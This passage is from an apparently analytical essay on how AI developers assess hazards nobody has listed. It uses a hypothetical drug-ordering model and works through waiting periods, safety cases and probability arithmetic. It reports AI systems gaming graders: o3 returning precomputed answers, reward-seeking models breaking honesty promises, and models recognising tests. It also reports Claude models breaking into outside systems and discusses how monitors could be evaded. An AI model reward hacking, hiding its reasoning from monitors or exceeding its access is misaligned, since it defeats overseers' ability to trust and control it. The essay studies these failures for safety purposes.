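| Weapons classifier | Yes | None |
| Training a model to refuse help with cyberattacks | Yes | None |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No | None |
| Staged release | No | Depends on which customers get the model first |
| Return to an older model (*rollback*) | No | None if the older model orders in the same way |
| Suspending every copy | No | Large, if someone acts within days |
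| Waiting before using a model in AI research | No | None |

**Staged release.** A trial with 1% of hospitals scattered across the country would miss the accident. If the developer instead gave the model to every hospital served by one regional warehouse, this might still be only 1% of customers, but the copies could trigger each other, and the developer could see the shortage while it was small. For hazards that involve many copies, a developer should limit the number of early users and choose ones who depend on each other.

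As with new medicines, a trial also has to be large enough to reveal rare problems. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of producing such an answer.

**Rollback and incident response.** When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it restored the old model while still working out the cause, much as in a symptom-based procedure. Rollback would be less useful for the drug accident, because the danger comes from the number of copies and may have existed for several versions. Suspending every copy would stop the orders, but hospitals would need staff who could place them by hand.

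OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its incident plan covers a broad range of events. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, so a news story about empty pharmacies could in principle start an investigation. Response teams contain incidents "if necessary" and look for the root cause. OpenAI does not say which symptoms would justify shutting a model down before anyone understood the cause.

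Such a rule would be hard to write for every use of a general-purpose model. Hospitals could more easily write one for themselves. For example, if stocks of any essential medicine fell below five days' supply, staff would take over the ordering and call the supplier and the developer. The rule would work for both the drug accident and an ordinary factory fire.

**Waiting periods.** In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive outlined principles for AI legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), meaning limits on AI systems building ever more capable successors. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*,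 2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

A wait gives people time to discover a hazard that nobody has described, provided that signs of it appear soon enough. Suppose these signs appear at random, on average once every m days. The chance of seeing at least one during a wait of t days is

1 − e^(−t/m)

| Average time between signs | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
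|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 21% | 63% | 78% |
| Two years | 2% | 8% | 12% |

On these assumptions, the longer waits are much more likely to reveal a hazard that shows up every couple of months, but even a 90-day wait would usually miss one that shows up every two years.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. He supposes that AI might go through six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total only 84 days, compared with roughly 12 to 18 months for waits of 60 to 90 days. Amodei replies to such criticism that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately improving its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay. This is true, but 14 days leaves little time to investigate an unfamiliar problem and design a solution.

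The wait also restricts only one use of a model, so by itself it would not stop a developer from selling the model to hospitals on the first day. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models, and according to Parekh it intends the pause to last until its classifiers for misuse improve. The pause gives people some protection from unnamed hazards, but when it ends depends on progress on named ones.

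### When general safeguards fail

Layers of AI safeguards can suffer common-cause failures, just as backup generators can. Suppose a developer has a filter on requests, a monitor of the model's actions, and an automated review of the logs, and each misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, all three will miss one event in 1,000. But if the developer builds all three from the same model, and that model cannot recognise one dangerous event in 20, all three will miss at least one in 20.

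Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and Parekh reports that the company's own models found many of them. These fixes should help against attacks nobody has planned yet, but Anthropic still needs people and different tools to look for the flaws its models tend to overlook.

Even a safeguard meant for unexpected events may be too small if the event is larger than its designers expected. The portable pumps at American reactors are useful only if they survive the flood or earthquake that disables the rest of the plant. In 2019 the NRC's commissioners voted 3 to 2 against a general requirement to protect this equipment from newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards, leaving the matter to plant-by-plant reviews. Similarly, a two-week stock of antibiotics would protect a hospital from a short interruption in supply, but not from one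 that lasted two months.

Responding to symptoms cannot undo harm that has already happened, and a decision that was reversible at first can become hard to reverse. If hospitals dismiss their purchasing staff after the model has worked well for a year, they may be unable to manage without it in an emergency. Hospitals could keep some of those staff, and developers could try a model in one region or withhold its weights for longer. These precautions cost money even when there is no hazard.

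## Adversarial optimization by capable AI systems

In the drug accident, nothing tries to defeat the precautions. If hospitals hold two weeks of stock, the copies of the model don't look for a way to use it up. But when a safeguard blocks a capable AI system that is pursuing a goal, the system may try other routes, and the one that works may be one nobody has listed.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

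Suppose safeguards cover 99% of the paths to some harmful outcome. A random fault that takes one path gets past them 1% of the time. A system that tries n independent paths finds at least one uncovered path with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 500 paths this is about 99%. Better coverage helps, but it has to be very good:

| Paths tried | 99% covered | 99.9% covered | 99.99% covered |
|---|---|---|---|
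| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% | 5% |

Collman and colleagues likewise warn that a defence covering 99% of a threat surface can succeed only 1% of the time.

The formula assumes that each path is covered or uncovered independently of the others. If the 500 attempts are variations on five tricks, and the safeguards stop either every variation of a trick or none, the system effectively has five tries and its chance of success falls to about 5%. But a system that learns from its failures may choose paths better than at random. If one in ten of the paths it picks is uncovered, it needs only 44 tries to reach 99%. The 99% figure is therefore not an estimate for any real model, which could have a much lower chance of success or could reach 99% in far fewer tries.

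### Blocking one strategy at a time

In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes what might happen if developers blocked each bad strategy as they noticed it. His example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts designing a new one. After several more patches, it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. Eventually it thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer edit it.

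The AI keeps finding substitutes for the banned action because, as *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains, that action probably scored highly on the AI's criterion, and a very similar one may score nearly as well.

Adversarial optimization requires three conditions: the AI searches for whatever satisfies a criterion, there are too many similar actions for people to list, and the developers cannot specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who bans the centre square can check the other eight. Chess fails the third, because its rules define winning exactly.

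A hazard list with a safeguard for each entry works much like the programmers' patches. If a system keeps searching for other strategies after each safeguard is added, the remaining harm will come mostly from unlisted hazards. Arbital therefore recommends listing what an AI may do instead of what it may not. A hospital could list approved products and fixed quantities for a model that orders medicine. Such a list would be much harder to write for a general assistant, which people value partly because it can do things nobody planned for.

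In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the basic concern but thought sensible people would not build an AI that maximises a goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design "looks totally doomed". Frontier developers don't write goals into their models this way, but they do reward models for success and penalise the bad behaviour they notice, which is similar enough that the problem remains serious.

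A developer can also go wrong before adding any patches. Yudkowsky, in *Unforeseen maximum*, describes a programmer who chooses a goal U because the best way to achieve it seems to be X, which is good. But the AI can also do X′, which the programmer never considered. With V for what people actually value,

U(X′) > U(X), but V(X′) < V(X)

In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to increase how much it can compress the data it receives. He expected this to lead to science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would gain more compression by building a device that encrypts long runs of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. With the key, data that had looked random would compress to almost nothing.

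No one had named that hazard to the speaker until the questions began. Yudkowsky suspects that people overlook such options because they naturally search for plans that are normal and worthwhile. If he is right, a safety team that imagines how a model will pursue its target will tend to list the sensible ways and miss the strange ones.

### Four ways a measure can fail

These are cases of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided such failures into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. Suppose a developer rewards its drug-ordering model for reducing the number of shortages that hospitals report:

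| Kind | Why the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | It matches the goal imperfectly | The version of the model with the best score was partly lucky |
| Extremal | It stops matching the goal at extreme values | Some extra stock prevents shortages, but a huge amount leaves other hospitals with none |
| Causal | It goes along with the goal without causing it | Well-run hospitals report few shortages, but discouraging reports brings in no medicine |
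| Adversarial | Someone or something games it | The model relabels shortages so that nobody counts them |

*Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to deal with, because a developer can use Bayes' rule to allow for luck. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, since a system's behaviour may change sharply as it becomes more powerful.

The damage from optimizing a flawed measure depends on how badly the measure can be wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the measure is wildly wrong. If huge errors are common enough, the highest-scoring action out of a million is likely to owe its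 score to one. An unnamed hazard that scores well is an error of this kind, and an AI system that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not cover adversarial failures because the models in its experiments were too weak to cause them. It warned that its results might not hold for stronger models.

### A dispute about terrorism

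Terrorism analysts had already argued about whether ordinary risk assessment works against an opponent who adapts. The US Department of Homeland Security had borrowed probabilistic risk assessment from engineering and calculated risk as the probability of an attack times the probability that it succeeds times the damage. In 2010 Barry Ezell and colleagues defended this approach, saying these probabilities were not fundamentally different from those for natural disasters.

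*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that an attacker who learns what analysts predict can make the prediction wrong. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns of the ranking. He avoids the top two because the government will have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail. He chooses the third instead of the one the analysts ranked most likely.

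Keeping the ranking secret does not solve the problem. In another example, an attack has a 30% chance of success at port A and 60% at port B. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The government can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or both ports lightly, cutting them to 200,000.

The usual analysis predicts an attack on B and puts all the protection there. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would succeed. There is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and attacks A instead. The expected number of lives saved is then

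B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Past data can mislead too. In a third example, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, so A looks like the greater weakness. But the attackers had used nearly all their elite members for A. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time at A and 91% at B, while ordinary ones succeeded 5% of the time at A and 10% at B. B was therefore the greater weakness against both groups. Similarly, a safeguard that has stopped nearly every attack may have faced only weak models.

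Ezell replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. Both points are right, but toy examples cannot show how often the usual method leads to bad decisions.

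They recommend choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss under the worst plausible set of attack probabilities. This helps when the attacker knows more about the two ports than the government does, but the government must still have listed both ports as possible targets. Their other recommendation, building infrastructure that can recover from many kinds of disruption, is more useful for a target nobody has considered.

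Wisakanto and colleagues see a similar problem for AI. A system that can discover and exploit unknown failure modes has no fixed failure rate that an analyst could calculate from its parts.

### Reward hacking by frontier models

Terrorists intend to do harm, but an AI model might find a harmful method while trying to do well at an innocent task. Researchers have long catalogued *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective in a way its designers did not want. In one well-known case, a program playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The program had no concept of a race, so such cases were weak evidence about how systems that understand what people want would behave.

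METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that seem to understand that they are acting against the user's intention. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task or its scoring. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, for example, o3 returned an answer that the scoring software had already calculated. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

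An early version of o3 engaged in reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on one large set of METR's tasks. On another set it was more than 43 times as common, perhaps because the model could see exactly how METR would score it, and on one task it happened in every run. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, where o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each wording, the increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

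METR considered the cheating itself fairly benign, since it was easy to spot and mostly produced programs that obviously did not work. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agent used a previously unknown vulnerability, so no list could have included that flaw, even though OpenAI had already named this kind of hazard.

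### Reward-seeking and how traits spread

A model may learn a particular trick, or it may learn the more general habit of working out what its grader, the process that scores it, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this habit *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

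The researchers separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents implying that the grader valued finishing tasks above honesty and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. A second copy got documents implying the reverse. Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

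| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

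However, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

The explanation may lie in how reinforcement learning selects behaviour. Suppose 20% of a model's practice answers involve reasoning about the grader. Those answers score better, so training gives them an average weight of 1.5, against 0.875 for the others. They then make up 0.2 × 1.5 = 30% of what the model learns from, even though nobody set out to reward that kind of reasoning. The *Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, expresses this as

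change in average trait = Cov(w, z)

where z is the trait, w is the weight relative to the average, and Cov is their covariance, here 0.1. (The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait as it passes on.) *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on features inside a model that was learning to solve maths problems. To remove the second term, the researchers trained only the later layers of the model, so the features themselves could not change. The equation predicted changes in how often the features appeared accurately. A feature's initial correlation with reward indicated whether it would become more or less common, but the size of the change varied.

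Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A trick that works on one kind of task in a thousand helps only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help on all of them. More varied training is also a standard remedy for bad habits that a model learned in a narrow setting, so developers who use it for that purpose may make reward-seeking more likely.

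Reward-seeking is now a named trait, but it could lead to harms that nobody has named, because a reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it thinks someone will reward. It also makes tests less informative. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised an experiment as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. If such a model passes a test, that is weak evidence that it will behave the same way elsewhere.

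### Replies and how well they last

Current models are much less single-minded than the AI in the heroin story. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing them as many computations that particular contexts switch on. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat. A model that cheats on one task but behaves well on many others is not trying 500 paths to the same goal.

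This is a good reason not to apply the arithmetic directly to one conversation with one model. But training is also a search. The model makes a vast number of attempts and the developer's software reinforces whatever scores well, so training can find an unlisted path even if the model never persists at anything. The reply will also weaken if longer training makes models more consistent in pursuing reward, as it seems to have done with o3.

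Another reply is that models cannot use most of the gaps. If a model can exploit only one uncovered path in ten, the chance that at least one of 500 tries succeeds falls from 99% to 39%. If it can exploit half of them, the chance is 92%. Anthropic has made a related argument about its models' limited ability to act covertly. This reply weakens more directly than the others as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

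Failed attempts also leave traces. Suppose 1% of paths are uncovered, and each failed attempt has a probability d of being noticed, after which people stop the system. If it otherwise keeps trying, the chance that it gets through first is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99d)

If people notice half of failures, this is only 2%, and if they notice 5%, it is still only 17%. If they notice one in a thousand, it is 91%. A developer with imperfect coverage can therefore still be fairly safe if it notices failures and acts on them.

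For now, many attempts are easy to notice. o3 often described its cheating openly, and METR (2025) found that when a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that it had used the clue. This may not last, because more capable models might need less written reasoning, and developers might train them to reason in forms people can't read. METR also warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat more subtly, which is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy. It suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring instead, and checking more carefully if the obvious cheating stops.

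Defenders can also use AI to search. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an AI on many experiments on another model, so that it can answer questions such as when that model underperforms on purpose. This is a research plan with no results yet. In the earlier example, finding and closing nine in ten of the gaps would raise coverage from 99% to 99.9% and cut the chance of a breach in 500 tries to 39%.

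Growing capability need not make gaps in safety tests harder to find, since developers could use better models to search for them. Developers can also rerun a test thousands of times, examine the system's internals, and delay its release while they fix what they find. But a single missed gap may be enough for the system to exploit, so developers have to find nearly all of them. They also have to trust the model doing the searching, which is hard if it comes from the same training process as the system being tested. It may share that system's blind spots or its tendency to produce answers that graders favor.

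## Demonstrating safety instead of listing hazards

A developer that works from a hazard list can release a model unless its tests find something wrong. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed reversing the burden of proof, an approach they called *affirmative safety*. Before going ahead, the developer would have to present evidence that its activities keep risk below a regulator's limit, so not knowing what a model might do would count against releasing it.

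Suppose the company with the drug-ordering model has passed the tests for its four listed hazards. If regulation relies on a hazard list, the company can start selling to hospitals. Under affirmative safety, a regulator who has never imagined a run on antibiotics can still ask why the company thinks thousands of copies of the model can safely order a country's medicines, and the company can't answer with four test results about other dangers.

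However, Wasil and colleagues had particular risks in mind, so a regulator would still have to choose which ones to limit. Someone other than the developer also has to judge the evidence. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate, although the policy says that third parties would ideally do this for the whole industry. If Anthropic builds a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

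### From a claim about total risk to evidence

Developers can present such a demonstration as a *safety case*. Marie Buhl and colleagues described this in 2024 as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Joshua Clymer and colleagues had set out steps for building one earlier that year. The table adapts them to the drug-ordering model:

| Step | What the company writes | What someone has to list |
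|---|---|---|
| State the top claim | The model has less than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe next year | Nothing, if the outcome defines "catastrophe" |
| Describe the setting | Thousands of copies order medicines for hospitals | The parts of the world that matter |
| Replace "catastrophe" with concrete outcomes | Nobody steals the model; no hospital runs out of medicine | The unacceptable outcomes |
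| Examine each part | The monitor misses a bad order | The ways each part can fail |
| Examine the parts together | One copy's order changes what the others do | The interactions |
| Attach evidence | Simulations, test results and records | The tests |

The top claim of a safety case covers every hazard, including unnamed ones, but the developer has to list hazards again when it replaces "catastrophe" with outcomes it can study. Clymer and colleagues ask the developer to justify this step by arguing that no catastrophe can happen unless one of the listed outcomes does. The developer is then claiming that its list is complete, which is as hard to establish here as anywhere else. A safety case at least puts that claim in writing, so critics can challenge it.

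A developer might support the top claim without going through a list of hazards by showing that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it can't affect enough of the world to cause one, that a mathematical proof rules one out, or that enough trials have passed without a failure.

### Systems that are too weak or too confined

It is obvious without a list of hazards that an ordinary chess program can't kill a thousand people, but arguing that a frontier model is incapable of such harm usually requires one. Testers describe ways the model could cause harm, choose tasks it would have to complete in each case, and check whether it fails them. They learn nothing about routes to harm that require different tasks.

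A more general weakness in a model can also rule out routes that no one has listed. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 was not reliable enough at complex tasks, or good enough at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, to carry out an elaborate plan unnoticed. If so, the argument applies even to elaborate plans that nobody at Anthropic has thought of. But the argument weakens as models improve, and Anthropic's policy expects developers to rely heavily on such limitations only at first. It also doesn't apply to the drug accident, which requires only the ability to order medicine.

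Confinement works even if the model is very capable. Suppose copies of the model order medicines for 20 of a country's 2,000 hospitals, and the hospitals' bank won't let them spend more than the usual budget. That budget is 1% of the country's spending on medicines, so it seems the copies could disrupt at most about 1% of the supply, whatever they did.

But if a cheap antibiotic accounts for only 0.5% of national spending, those 20 budgets could buy twice the country's normal supply of it. The company must know that quantity matters more than money, and must limit the quantity of each medicine. A developer that confines a model therefore needs a list of the ways the model can affect the world. This list may be much shorter than a list of hazards, especially if the model has one narrow job.

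The limits also have to hold in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which an outside partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had given the models access to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into other organisations' systems. Any safety case that relied on the isolation of those tests would have been wrong, no matter how careful the rest of its reasoning was.

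### A proof about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers aim for mathematical guarantees of safety. In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states what must not happen, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification within the world model.

For the drug orders, the world model would describe hospitals, warehouses, patients and deliveries. The specification might require that no hospital's stock of any essential medicine fall below two days' supply. A successful proof would cover every order the copies could place, including strategies nobody had imagined, which no amount of testing could do.

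The proof can cover unnamed causes as well. If the world model lets any delivery take between one and 30 days, the guarantee holds for a late delivery whether the cause is a strike, a flood or something nobody has thought of. The engineers have to specify which quantities can vary and by how much, but not why.

The world model and the specification can still leave out a quantity, such as the shelf life of medicines. Suppose the world model assumes that stored medicines stay usable, and the copies keep the shelves full of antibiotics that are about to expire. Every hospital meets the specification on paper while patients go without treatment. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover this hazard because neither the world model nor the specification included it.

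This approach seems promising for narrow systems with a few well-understood effects. A system that only orders medicine might qualify, if the engineers include expiry dates. For a general assistant, the world model would have to describe most of what people do with advice, software and money. Dalrymple and colleagues treat building such models as a major research problem.

### Trials without a failure

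Statisticians have a simple rule for interpreting a run of trials with no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give such a run at least a 5% chance is roughly 3/n:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the *rule of three*, a developer needs about 30,000 representative trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 per trial. The testers don't have to know what could cause a failure, so the result covers unnamed hazards as long as those hazards can occur in the trials and the testers would recognise the harm.

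The cost depends on what counts as a trial:

| One trial | What 30,000 trials require | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy places one order | A short test on a computer | Anything that takes several copies |
| A simulated month of orders for the whole country | 2,500 simulated years | Anything missing from the simulation |
| A real year of national use | 30,000 years | Hazards that arise as the world changes |

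The trials that are easy to run also provide little evidence about the total number of failures. If the copies place a million orders a year, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 per order would allow 100 failures a year. To show that the yearly chance of any failure is at most 1 in 10,000, the company would need to show a rate of about 1 in 10 billion per order, which takes about 30 billion trials without a failure.

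If testers notice only half of the failures, they need 60,000 trials instead of 30,000. Anthropic's search for break-ins shows how easily this happens. The company first examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had missed a group of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no other case as serious. The rule of three applies only when there are no failures, but the equivalent calculation for four failures would suggest a rate below about 1 in 50 million per transcript, if the transcripts were a fair sample of future use. However, the first stage of the scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and could not have found a harmful act that left no such sign. The low rate therefore applies only to hazards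 of a kind Anthropic was already looking for. Even that rate would be misleading if the model recognised tests and behaved better in them.

### Anthropic's arguments for completeness

Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a compelling case about unevaluated threat models. Taken literally, this requirement would cover hazards that nobody has named, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would satisfy it.

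Before version 3, the policy also required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model passed a certain threshold for automating AI research. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had to identify the "most immediate and relevant" misalignment risks and explain how it had mitigated them, so even the affirmative case began with a list of risks. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but it was finding that harder to rule out and had promised to write reports on sabotage anyway.

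In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised demonstrating safety. Samuel Bowman explains in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that they ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. They then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) said in the report that its general evidence gave strong reassurance about harm that would require a model to act reliably for a long time without being detected, but less about harm from a single action.

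The February 2026 report lists eight pathways, such as planting hidden flaws in code and sabotaging safety research. Anthropic calls them "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each would give fairly high confidence against catastrophic sabotage as a whole. It admits that nobody deeply understands the full range of such risks. It claims that these pathways, along with others that have similar risk factors and similar safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk", but does not argue that the list is sufficient.

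This claim is more credible for some unlisted pathways than for others, because Anthropic's evidence depends on how often the model must misbehave and how difficult the actions are:

| What the pathway requires | Example | Why Anthropic expects to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Many simple actions | Doing slightly worse work throughout safety research | Its tests would probably have revealed so persistent a tendency |
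| A few difficult actions | Copying the model to an outside server | The model would probably make a visible mistake or write down its plan |
| One simple action | Closing a genuine security alert as a duplicate | Neither reason applies |

The last example is invented. Anthropic does not describe any of its eight pathways as requiring only rare and simple actions, though it says the requirements for sabotage at other AI companies vary. If one such action could lead to catastrophe, the general evidence would provide little assurance of safety, and a representative sample of pathways should include some that require only such actions.

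In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment into three terms:

total = listed pathways + other pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

For the eight pathways it lists, Anthropic multiplies the probability of each type of misalignment by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would not prevent. A separate term covers all other pathways. Under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient", Anthropic argues that this term is small. It says it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could identify. For each one, it believes the harm is unlikely or that people would detect and stop it.

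Giving the other pathways their own term is an improvement, because readers can see which assumption the total depends on. But the argument for a small value is just that someone tried hard to think of other pathways. A careful search is some evidence, but its strength depends on how often such searches succeed, and the scientists in Stanford's examples also tried hard to think of alternatives but missed some.

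Mowshowitz's more precise objection is that the eight pathways would count for much only if they were a "held out test set". In machine learning, developers hold back some data during training to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. Anthropic knew about its eight pathways when it designed its safeguards and arguments, so its success with them doesn't show how it would do with a ninth.

Even a proper test of this kind would need more than eight pathways. Suppose outsiders drew eight at random from all possible pathways, and Anthropic's existing safeguards handled every one. That result would still have a 5% chance of occurring if the safeguards failed on 31% of all pathways (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). With 60 pathways and no failures, that 31% would fall to about 5%. No one can draw at random from pathways that nobody has described, but outsiders could write new ones without seeing the safeguards,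 which would be a much better test than the current argument.

The term for other pathways also covers only misalignment. Anthropic's definition requires something that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, and it excludes honest mistakes. A copy that orders a little extra medicine during a shortage doesn't meet that definition, so the sum would not include the drug accident. The policy also doesn't now require Anthropic to argue that the risk from threat models outside the report is small, only to give the criteria it used to choose the ones inside.

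### The change from "very low" to "low"

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic sabotage "very low but not negligible". In August it rated the corresponding risk "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. Mowshowitz writes that the company still thought its arguments probably supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

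That seems a reasonable response to a surprise, even though the incidents did not fit neatly into any of the eight pathways. The size of the change is hard to judge because neither rating corresponds to a published probability. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium".

The timing also weakens the February rating. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report. Anthropic did not discover it until August. In a safety case, the absence of known incidents is evidence only if the developer would probably have known about one.

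Another February rating, the one for biological weapons, relied on a safeguard that was partly missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted eleven months. Anthropic has since raised that rating too, from "very low" to "low". People had named the hazard and built a safeguard for it, but nobody had checked that it was always on.

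### Arguments that confirm what their authors believe

Nancy Leveson, who helped to develop STPA, warned in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe by searching for hazards throughout the design.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Haddon-Cave concluded that the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after about 30 years of service. Its main contractor left about 40% of the hazards open and another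 30% unclassified.

The safety case did include the risk of fire in that part of the aircraft, but wrongly rated it improbable. So the Nimrod is good evidence that a safety case can hide a named hazard, and weaker evidence about unnamed ones. The 30 years of service should not have reassured anyone, because by the rule of three, 30 years without a disaster of this kind are consistent with a rate as high as one every ten years across the fleet.

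The engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger, but think people can counter it within a safety case. In their approach, called Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers look for *defeaters*, specific reasons a step in the argument might be wrong. They record each defeater and either answer it, change the argument or explain why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

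This can lead people to new hazards. Suppose the drug company writes, "A mistaken order can do little harm, because each copy buys for only one hospital." A reviewer who asks how mistaken orders could still do serious harm, even if each copy buys for only one hospital, may think of many copies making the same mistake together. The written claim gives the reviewer something specific to question, much as HAZOP's guide words do. But the list of defeaters can be incomplete too, and an unwritten assumption is easy to miss.

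Anthropic did some of this in its February report, which named 13 assumptions behind its argument and the circumstances that would cast doubt on each. For example, Anthropic would need to revisit the argument if fewer than 25 technical staff could meaningfully see what a new model was doing in a setting where one of the pathways applied. But it did not list the description of a new pathway as a reason to revise the argument in any of the 13 entries.

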